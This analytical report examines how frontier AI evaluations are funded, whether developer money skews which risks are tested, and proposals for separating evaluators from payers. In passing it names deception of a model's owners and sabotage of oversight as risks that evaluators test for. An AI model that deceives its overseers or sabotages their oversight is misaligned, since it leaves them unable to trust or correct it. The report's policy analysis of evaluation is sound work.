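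The finding about hijacking is useful to anyone who might deploy these models, whatever the motive for the study. But a government that wants its own companies to win has something like a commercial interest, and it is more likely to publicise the faults of a foreign model. DeepSeek's models are also easier to criticise because anyone can download them, so the centre could test them without the company's agreement. It would need OpenAI's agreement to test an unreleased OpenAI model.

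Government testing for cyberattack and biological weapons risks continued in both the US and Europe, and AI developers and Coefficient Giving have mainly paid for the same kinds of tests. Work on bias and fairness lost government support and had few other wealthy funders. Public money could have filled that gap, but governments have mostly shared the private funders' priorities. The exception is the EU, whose AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

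Political control is at least more public than a developer's. Kyle and Lutnick announced their changes and gave reasons, and voters and legislators could object. When Anthropic decides which proposals to fund from its own budget, nobody outside the company learns what it turned down.

Governments also have commercial interests in AI that can conflict with testing it. The British government estimates that checking AI systems could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to the country by 2030, and the package that increased the AI Security Institute's funding also added £60 million to a state fund that invests in British AI companies. The same package created an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits go to the lab, not the institute, but ministers who rely on two companies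 for such a large contribution have a reason to stay on good terms with them while the institute tests their models.

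## Whether developer money changes which risks get measured

Developers, philanthropists and governments have mostly paid for tests of the same dangers, namely weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Critics suspect that developers' money is part of the reason. Their suspicion involves two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that funding biases results. If so, evaluators paid by a developer would report more reassuring findings than evaluators the developer didn't pay who ran the same test on the same model. Researchers could look for such pairs of studies, and for developer-funded studies that were never published. If both groups consistently reached the same findings, and few studies had gone unpublished, the claim would be hard to maintain.

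The other claim, agenda-setting, is that developer funding steers attention towards some risks and away from others. If developer-funded research covered different topics from other research, and cost and difficulty couldn't explain the difference, that would be good evidence for the claim. It would be stronger evidence if researchers changed topics when a developer's money arrived or ran out. The claim would look weaker if funders with no commercial interest in AI chose the same topics, or if developers often paid for tests likely to embarrass them.

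The main studies of AI evaluation so far count who tests what, but don't make either comparison directly. Researchers have studied sponsorship for much longer in medicine and nutrition, though these fields are an imperfect analogy for AI.

### Who runs and funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 done by others, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards.

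The funding was also significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Suppose, for example, that ten funders pay for 40 evaluations, an average of four each. If the funders were assigned at random, one of them might easily end up with seven or eight evaluations, but two of them would be unlikely to end up with 30 between them.

However, almost any young field with a few rich donors would look concentrated compared with a lottery, because Coefficient Giving can afford far more grants than a small foundation can, and evaluators with a good record attract more money. Concentration does make it easier for funders to set the agenda, because a handful of them can leave a subject without support by not being interested in it. But the recurring funders include charities and governments as well as companies, and the finding doesn't show whose preferences prevailed.

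The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, a limitation noted in the paper, so it would miss any undisclosed payments from Anthropic's 2024 initiative. Developers can also leave tests out of their system cards. Foundations usually publish their grants, while companies often keep contracts private, so developers probably pay for a larger share of outside testing than the map shows. No map of existing evaluations can include studies that were never funded, though these would matter most to someone investigating agenda-setting.

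Who runs the tests may affect the content of system cards more than the concentration of funders does. If developers run 68% of the tests themselves, their internal decisions affect what the cards cover far more than their grants to outsiders do.

### What developers report about social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

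Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for a result that a reader could properly understand. Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

The gap is large, but the way the researchers collected their sources probably exaggerates it. They searched for outside papers by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was included because its authors had measured bias. They included developers' launch reports whether or not the reports covered any of the seven subjects.

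Differences between developers are more informative. The table lists average scores for four companies and two non-profits, EleutherAI and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI).

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
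| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| EleutherAI | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Ai2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Across all seven subjects, reports by companies and by non-profits both averaged 0.56 at release, against 0.77 for universities and 0.36 for government developers. If commercial interest were the main reason for thin reporting, non-profits should have scored much higher than companies. One developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources.

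Environmental costs are the exception. Universities and non-profits reported these in more detail, with more than four times the odds of a higher score. The average score for all developers fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Only four models came out in the earlier quarter and 11 in the later one, but the researchers also found declines when they compared successive models from the same developer. Developers must still be able to measure energy use, but an interviewee from a company said the subject had become touchy and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad".

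The decline in reporting on bias is less clear. Another interviewee said that, given the political climate, bias was "something we downplay", and Meta's later reports covered it in less detail than its earlier ones. But the average for all developers recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

The ten interviews from September 2025 are the most direct evidence of motive. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Ten anonymous people cannot represent an industry, but they had little reason to exaggerate their employers' faults.

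This evidence concerns what developers publish about their own models. Reuel and colleagues did not compare outside studies by who funded them, so they cannot show how a developer's grant affects a recipient's choice of topic. They also left out reports by the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research because these cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study therefore can't show that catastrophic risks get more attention than social ones. Some of the researchers had helped build models or evaluations in the sample, although the team applied the same procedure to everyone's work.

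### The benchmarks that developers advertise

Developers' advertising is even more selective than their system cards. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark in the launch announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. None of the 231 benchmarks they found addressed bias, potential harms or safety. Ten of the 15 most popular tested mathematics at least in part.

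The researchers deliberately left out system cards, where developers usually report safety results, so the absence of safety benchmarks from the dataset doesn't show that developers skipped safety testing. The dataset does show which qualities developers compete on in public. An academic who wants a benchmark to become famous has a better chance if it measures mathematical ability than if it measures discrimination, even if no developer pays for either.

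Industry also writes many of the tests it advertises. About 44% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49% and 33%. Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI alone created ten. An author's employer is only a rough guide to who paid, because a professor may have a company grant and someone in industry may work for a firm that has no frontier model. The data also cover only one year of announcements, so the older benchmarks in them are the ones that stayed popular. This makes it hard to be sure that industry's share is growing.

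About 63% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, so a developer can choose tests on which its model looks good, and a customer often cannot find a competitor's score on the same tests.

The people who build a benchmark can't control how developers use its scores. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was the benchmark that Western developers used most widely. Its builders wanted to help researchers study how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't check, but developers mostly quote the score as evidence that a model is clever. A charity that paid for a safety benchmark could find developers using its scores to market their models.

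### Which risks get little attention, and from whom

Academics often study social harms such as bias, unequal performance and harmful content in detail, but usually after a model's release. Testing for these harms is weaker before release, when a bad result could still change the product. Developers report on them less thoroughly, and the British and American institutes have moved away from work on bias.

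Outsiders can't properly study environmental costs and working conditions without information from the developer. Only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and there were almost no outside studies of it. Giving a university $500,000 to study the conditions of content moderators would achieve little if no developer disclosed how many it used, or in which countries. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't even reveal the zip code of their data centres, which makes it difficult to estimate the emissions from a given amount of electricity.

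Evaluations also neglect effects that depend on how people use AI over time. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that evaluations concentrated on what text models could do and underassessed interaction with people and effects on wider systems. They add that emerging standards have much the same emphasis. Developers' grants for research on wellbeing and mental health should fill part of this gap, but they are recent and cover only one kind of interaction.

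Outside testing also has geographical gaps. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the main specialist organisations that assess the safety of frontier models are all in the United States and the United Kingdom. Several concentrate on one kind of work: Apollo Research on deception, SecureBio on biological risks and Transluce on methods that look inside a model. A developer that wants an outside test of deception before a release knows which organisation to ask, but it might not find anyone with the staff to test equally thoroughly, in three weeks, how its model treats speakers of Hausa. Reuel and colleagues point out that less popular models get less outside testing of any sort.

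A little philanthropic money goes to this neglected work. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the study of social impacts. The grant pays for a public dashboard for comparing evaluation results. It is less than a fifth of the smallest grant that the AI Safety Fund offered for biosecurity in 2024.

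### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Medical researchers can check whether sponsors bias results because they have thousands of broadly similar trials, most of which declare who paid. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

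| Outcome, industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product appeared effective | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would do so. Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as moderate quality and the evidence on studies' conclusions as low quality. Most of the important questions in AI safety are about harms, but the review's confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might make a favourable result much more likely, less likely or neither.

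The sponsored studies hid treatment assignments from participants and staff at least as well as the others did, and the reviewers found no difference on most other standard checks. The bias evidently came from something these checks don't detect, possibly the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same one. Doctors can't learn from such a trial, even a flawless one, whether a competitor's drug is better.

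Company-funded drug trials may report better results because companies pay for trials of drugs that are likely to work. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) accounted for this by using psychiatric trials, in which different sponsors often compare exactly the same drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial. The observable features of the trials did not explain the difference, but unpublished results accounted for an important part of it. Oostrom thinks that registering trials in advance may help.

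Mixed funding may reduce the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and about 80% of those that also had other funders. This is weak support for pooled funds that include charities, because the most cited trials are an unusual sample and the two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment.

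Applying any of these numbers to AI would be a mistake. A drug company nearly always wants to show that its product works, while an AI developer wants its model to score high on mathematics and low on helping with weapons. A drug company also often designs and runs the trial it pays for. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's internal evaluation, which should carry more risk than a grant to a university that keeps control of its method.

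The lesson about method from medical research does apply to AI evaluations. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had strong safeguards against biased results. But the medical evidence suggests that good procedure alone can't rule out a sponsor's influence, because a sponsor can also affect which comparison people make and which results they see.

### Sponsorship and the choice of questions

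Sponsors' influence on the choice of research topics has also been studied. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, described 36 articles on the subject that she and her colleagues had found. Nineteen compared the topics of studies with different sponsors and showed that industry tended to favour questions about products and activities that someone could sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, and ten asked researchers about their experiences.

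In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017) classified 213 trials of diets and other nutritional treatments for obesity. Two-thirds of the trials sponsored by the food industry tested changes to specific nutrients, which a company can use to reformulate or market a product. Trials without industry funding were significantly more likely to deal with people's eating behaviour.

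*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also describes a separate study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. That study found that 40% of the projects concentrated on lack of exercise and 10% on highly processed food. *The Science for Profit Model* explains that a company might want this because it can fund sound research whose subject guarantees "safe" outcomes. For example, a good study of exercise would not show whether a soft drinks manufacturer's products are harmful.

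Two findings suggest that industry funding does not explain every gap in research. Fabbri and colleagues found that hardly any trials considered how processed the food was, regardless of who funded them. If industry money were the only cause, the independent trials should have filled the gap. Governments can influence research too, as *How governments influence public health research* describes.

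The evidence from outside the food industry is also mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found that links with companies skewed universities' research towards private needs, while others found no significant effect. Most of these studies relied on surveys, interviews or individual cases, and researchers may not notice what influenced their choice of subject. Someone who spent ten years on biosecurity because grants were available might sincerely say they had always found it the most interesting problem.

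The comparison with food companies doesn't fit AI developers well. Anthropic and OpenAI pay scientists to test whether their products could cause large-scale harm. These tests are hardly "safe" in the sense that *The Science for Profit Model* describes, because a bad result can delay a release.

The theory of safe subjects works better for environmental impact, which developers have mostly stopped reporting, than for weapons. Dangerous capabilities may have some publicity value, since a model that might help to make a weapon seems very powerful. Baack and colleagues make a similar point about GPQA Diamond, where a high score can suggest that a model's abilities are outrunning human supervision. But publicity doesn't require expensive laboratory work, and developers leave their weapons tests out of the announcements they write for customers.

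### Other explanations for the focus on catastrophic risks

The most mundane explanation for what gets measured is that some things are easier to measure. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight developers had reported about biological risk by June 2025. (Ho and Berg work for Epoch AI, whose clients include several developers.) Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. No developer reported a trial of people doing physical laboratory work, although that would have answered one of the sceptics' main objections. Ho and Berg thought cost was a likely reason.

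Ease of measurement therefore explains quite well why developers prefer question-and-answer tests to laboratory experiments, but it explains less well which risks get measured. Researchers have had standard tests for bias for years, and energy use is easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive its owners. Yet deception has specialist evaluators and several funders, while reporting on energy use has collapsed.

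A second explanation is that many experts sincerely fear a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy published its first call for benchmarks before the AI Safety Fund or Anthropic published theirs, which supports this explanation. It also explains why some developers test most thoroughly for the dangers that would cost them most, which commercial interest can't explain. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, while xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had run any.

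Governments have their own reasons to measure AI risks. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier models are, and the institute measures capabilities that may pose risks. A security service would need to know whether a model can attack a power grid even if every developer stopped making grants. National security is a good explanation for governments' interest in weapons and hacking, but not for their interest in whether models might sabotage attempts to oversee them. Such sabotage was mainly a concern of AI safety researchers before governments took it up.

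Policy adds to the demand for capability tests. In 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. As Open Philanthropy pointed out in its second call, commitments that depend on a model's capabilities require accurate tests of them. A company that has promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of skill in biology needs a biology test. Companies have made no comparable promise about what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of bias, so nobody urgently needs a bias test.

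Finally, the funders share advisers, staff and ideas. This explains how one group's concerns became everyone's, more than it offers a rival explanation. Developers belong to the same network, which also makes the influence of money harder to isolate. If an Anthropic researcher writes an influential essay about a risk and a foundation then pays for tests of it, Anthropic has influenced the agenda without funding the grant.

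### How much of the pattern money explains

Developers' money has probably reinforced an existing focus on catastrophic risks, by paying for more tests and keeping more specialists employed in the same few subjects. It probably didn't create that focus, because donors with different interests had already chosen it and governments had separate reasons to want it. A developer acting on purely commercial grounds would also do better to leave its model's knowledge of viruses unexamined.

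The evidence for self-interest is stronger in narrower decisions. Developers reported less about energy use when the subject became embarrassing. The AI Safety Fund mostly limited its grants to models already available to customers, while Open Philanthropy asked for better access for outsiders and considered paying people to beat companies' reported scores. In these cases the developers and the charity broadly agreed about which dangers matter but differed over how much outside scrutiny to allow.

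The evidence on whether funding biases the results of AI evaluations consists only of individual cases. After taking money from the fund, SecureBio found that chatbots greatly helped novices, and Epoch AI published a poor score for a model whose developer had paid for the test. But critics and defenders who cite such cases can choose only from published studies. Oostrom's work suggests that much of the bias in medicine comes from studies going unpublished, and AI developers have no general duty to register an evaluation before they run it.

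Better data on topics would be fairly easy to produce. If the Frontier Model Forum published the subject of every proposal to the AI Safety Fund's second round, without applicants' names, researchers could compare what applicants wanted to study with what the fund chose. This comparison would still underestimate the fund's influence on what gets studied, because people who wanted to study discrimination would have read the calls and decided not to apply. Surveying evaluators before a call comes out, and again a year after the grants, would come closer to showing what the money had changed.

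### Whether testing puts the burden of proof on the public

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction object more fundamentally to testing for dangerous capabilities. They argue that it lets a company carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. American law, by contrast, requires a manufacturer to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The critics think that AI developers should likewise have to prove that their work won't end in catastrophe, and that evaluations take money and talented people away from the campaign for laws that would require such proof.

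This is also a claim about agenda-setting, though counting topics would not reveal it. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer a system in which it can release a model unless tests show a danger, and it can support that system by paying for good tests. Weak tests also benefit the developer under this system, because it can release a model if an evaluator with a small budget misses a dangerous ability. If the developer had to prove the model safe instead, the same weak test would give it no evidence to show a regulator.

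The best reply is that the burden of proof depends on the rule attached to a test, and the same test can be used with either rule. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, uncertainty counted against the company. It applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg thought the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they considered Anthropic's decision largely justified for the same reason.

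However, it did so under a policy that Anthropic wrote and can rewrite, which is the critics' point. Defenders of evaluations answer that legislators can't require developers to pass tests that don't exist, and that having organisations able to run the tests makes such a law easier to pass and enforce. Drug regulation also developed in stages. The United States had regulated medicines for decades before it began requiring manufacturers, in 1962, to prove that new ones worked.

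The two sides disagree most about what is politically possible. No current test can prove that a powerful model is safe, so requiring such proof would probably stop frontier development for some time. Many of the critics would welcome that. Evaluators who share their fears often doubt that any government would agree to it, and would rather have imperfect tests if development continues.

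## Proposals for separating the payer from the evaluator

AI developers often choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities they wanted to sell, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and they gave top ratings to many securities that depended on risky mortgages.

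An AI developer could shop for a lenient evaluator in the same way. Some proposals to prevent this would still let the developer choose its evaluator and would only make its payments public, while others would have someone else choose.

### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND among the Forum's founding members, so evaluators largely wrote the rules for their own work. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard, evaluators need open-ended query access to the model, enough computing and time to explore what they find, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. A developer may pay for the evaluation, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts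 of interest, including financial dependence.

SecureBio has published an account of how it applies these rules. It asks some companies to pay for an assessment and takes no money from others, and its public reports disclose which arrangement applied. Developers see a report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove results for being unfavourable. As written, this policy gives SecureBio more control than METR has at Anthropic, where the company decides what information is sensitive.

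AEF-1's main weakness is that it doesn't stop developers from shopping for a favorable evaluator. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can hire a different one next time, including one that never adopted the standard. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't replace the income an evaluator loses by writing a harsh report. Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. A university group that no developer invites could accept every condition and still have no unreleased model to test.

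### Limits on income from one developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors avoid depending on any single client for a material share of their revenue. In other fields, the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The paper does not set a number for AI but suggests that the limit may have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from six clients would get 16.7% from each, which exceeds both limits.

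Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year, $400,000 (10%) of it from one developer. The next year, the developer asks for six tests at $200,000 each. If the evaluator runs all six and its other income stays at $3.6 million, the developer would provide $1.2 million of its $4.8 million income, or 25%. To keep that share under 15%, the evaluator could accept only three of the tests, which would bring in $600,000 of $4.2 million (14.3%). To run all six, it would need more than $3.2 million in additional income from other sources.

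The result also depends on what counts as income. If $2.6 million of the evaluator's money comes from charitable grants, its other clients pay only $1 million in fees, and the three tests make up 37.5% of its fees but only 14.3% of its total income. If the developer also supplied $300,000 worth of tokens and these counted as income, the developer's share of the total would rise to 20%. A rule for AI evaluators would have to specify how to treat grants and free access, since many evaluators rely on them.

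Such limits are hardest on small specialists, while a large consulting firm such as Accenture can easily meet them. Tech Policy Press cites the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, so a limit based on the whole firm's revenue would probably not have caught the problem, even though the account mattered much more to the people who worked on it than to the firm. A better rule would apply the limit to the unit that does the evaluation, which in Accenture's case is Faculty. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors keep their audits strictly separate from consulting.

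An evaluator's staff can also depend on a developer if they hope to work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that these periods would restrict careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. One compromise in *Frontier AI Auditing* is to let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

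### A shared fund that chooses the assessors

A plan published in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 would end direct payments from AI developers to their assessors. Instead, each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. Leading companies were then investing $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors, and the smallest contribution would have roughly matched the AI Safety Fund's initial funding.

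An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set the requirements for assessors, select them and pay them. Assessors could work with the same company only for a set period. The fund would give them a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

If a fund supported by the companies chose and paid the assessors, much of the reward for leniency would disappear, because the company under assessment would no longer decide who gets the next job. But contributions would be voluntary, so a developer could cut its payments after a damaging report. It could also refuse to admit an assessor it disliked, and the fund would find it hard to penalize a company whose money it needs.

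Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. The plan cites the Meridian Institute's role as a precedent for independent administration, but that precedent no longer holds because the Forum now runs the AI Safety Fund itself.

### The Health Effects Institute

Shared funding has a much longer record in air pollution research. The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation founded in 1980, studies how pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers fund it jointly.

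Kalkar and colleagues point to its two committees, which assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. The Research Committee selects and oversees studies, and the Review Committee, which has no part in that work, judges the results. The people who chose a study, and who might want it to look worthwhile, therefore don't make the final judgment of its quality.

Being funded by both a regulator and the companies it regulates also helps keep the institute independent. The two often want different answers, so each has a reason to object if the other interferes. In 2000, the institute published a reanalysis of two influential studies that linked air pollution to early deaths. Industry had disputed the original findings, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them.

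| | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund under Meridian | AI Safety Fund under the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | A government regulator and vehicle makers | Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors | The same contributors' remaining money |
| Who runs it? | The institute | An outside non-profit | An association that the four companies founded |
| Who selects projects? | A committee independent of the sponsors | Unclear, but company experts were to sit on an advisory committee | Reviewers whom the Forum has not named |
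| Who judges the results? | A second committee | No separate body announced | No separate body announced |

The AI Safety Fund never had public money or a second committee, and in 2025 it lost its separate administrator. The Frontier Model Forum could fix some of these gaps at little expense by naming one outside committee to select projects and another to review the results.

The institute would be a less useful template for testing AI before release. Researchers don't need a car manufacturer's permission to study the air in a city, and they can take years to do it. An AI evaluator may have three weeks with a model that only its developer can provide. The institute's arrangements therefore suit grants for new benchmarks and uplift studies better than they suit urgent tests. Public money also brings political risk, since a government can withdraw its share if it dislikes the research.

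### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI systems. Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a version in which certification is voluntary for AI companies. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed groups of experts compete to check whether a company's systems achieve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that this separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. Companies would take part because certification earns public trust and makes their legal position more certain.

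However, the developer would usually still choose the verifier and pay it. The main protection against developers shopping for a lenient verifier is that the government can revoke that verifier's licence. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, doubts that this would work. To recognise leniency, a government would need staff who can second-guess technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. Weil argues that a government with such staff would have much less reason to outsource the checking.

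That objection is important but slightly overstated, because inspecting a sample of evaluations takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them. Weil's warning about legal protection is harder to answer. If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has little reason to reduce risks beyond what the certificate requires.

American legislators have taken up parts of the idea, as Kalkar and colleagues record.

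| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo assessment? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | The state's Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers must, every year from 2028 | No body specified |
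| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would have to, twice a year | The federal Department of Commerce |

(Weil wrote in July that the Californian bill, which would have given certified developers a shield from liability, had failed. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted two months later and mention no shield.)

Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. That phrase could exclude any auditor the developer pays, or only those who depend on the developer for much of their income. Under the looser reading, the developer could still choose and pay its own auditor.

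Illinois and the federal bill focus on catastrophic risks, so an evaluator could be independent of the developer and still test the same few dangers as before. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to cover everyday uses too. For example, they would have an IVO assess a model when it screens job applicants, but not necessarily when it drafts emails.

### A compulsory fund that assigns the verifier

Kalkar and colleagues would keep licensed IVOs but stop developers from choosing them. Their scheme has five steps:

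1. A law makes companies pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a scale that reflects the work involved.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for what kinds of work.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified IVOs to bid. Each bid explains the question, the methods and the evidence the IVO would need.
4. An independent committee oversees the choice. The company may object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick another.
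5. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.

Under the scheme, if a company withheld information, an IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. A separate reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

Parts of the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues exist elsewhere. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to pay for an expert review and can appoint the expert itself, and the European AI Office can appoint experts to evaluate a model. American law makes public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but the companies still hire the auditors themselves, so the proposal would go further than American financial regulation does.

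Some proponents of a legal requirement also describe a voluntary alternative, the irrevocable trust through which Meta funds its Oversight Board. The board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on the company for more once it is spent, which is why these proponents want a law.

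The main objection is that the scheme would be hard to put into practice. Most of its bodies don't exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, and bidding, approval, disputes over access and the test itself could easily take longer. The administrator could save time by assigning an IVO to a developer for a year and then rotating it, but it would still need enough qualified IVOs to choose from. If only one organisation can test properly for deception, a committee will have to choose it, just as the developer would have.

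### Liability insurance

Weil proposes a law requiring AI developers to insure themselves against claims for harm their AI causes. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would assess the risk itself or hire an evaluator to do it. Developers could still look for a cheap insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money paying the resulting claims.

Policies would normally last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's weights. If a developer were secretive, the insurer could charge more for the uncertainty, so the developer would save money by giving evaluators access. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which requires much less knowledge of AI than judging the models.

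Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. It began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Today, manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want it to be safe. But a company's AI agent might hack a stranger, whose safety matters less to the paying customer.

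Insurers may also fund tests that no single developer would. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. The owner has too little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection, but an insurer that covers most of the street benefits from it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain from a good public benchmark that helped all of them avoid claims.

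However, the system depends on courts making developers pay. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, developers are generally liable under current law only if they failed to take a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. If victims rarely win, insurers will rarely pay and will have little reason to investigate. Insurers would also focus mostly on harms that lead to lawsuits. That might improve testing for harm to individual users but would do little for research on effects spread thinly across society.

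Insurers may not want the business. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to a lack of information, because insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed a way to verify customers' security.

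Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and that some already cover AI errors. This shows insurers can price a new risk, but not that they would check it well. Weil accepts that insurance improves safety only when the rules are well designed, for example when they make the customer bear part of the loss.

The most difficult problem is a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion to lose would go bankrupt after paying for a small part of the damage, so its own expected loss would be just $1 million a year. It would therefore have little reason to look for the danger that worries many evaluators most.

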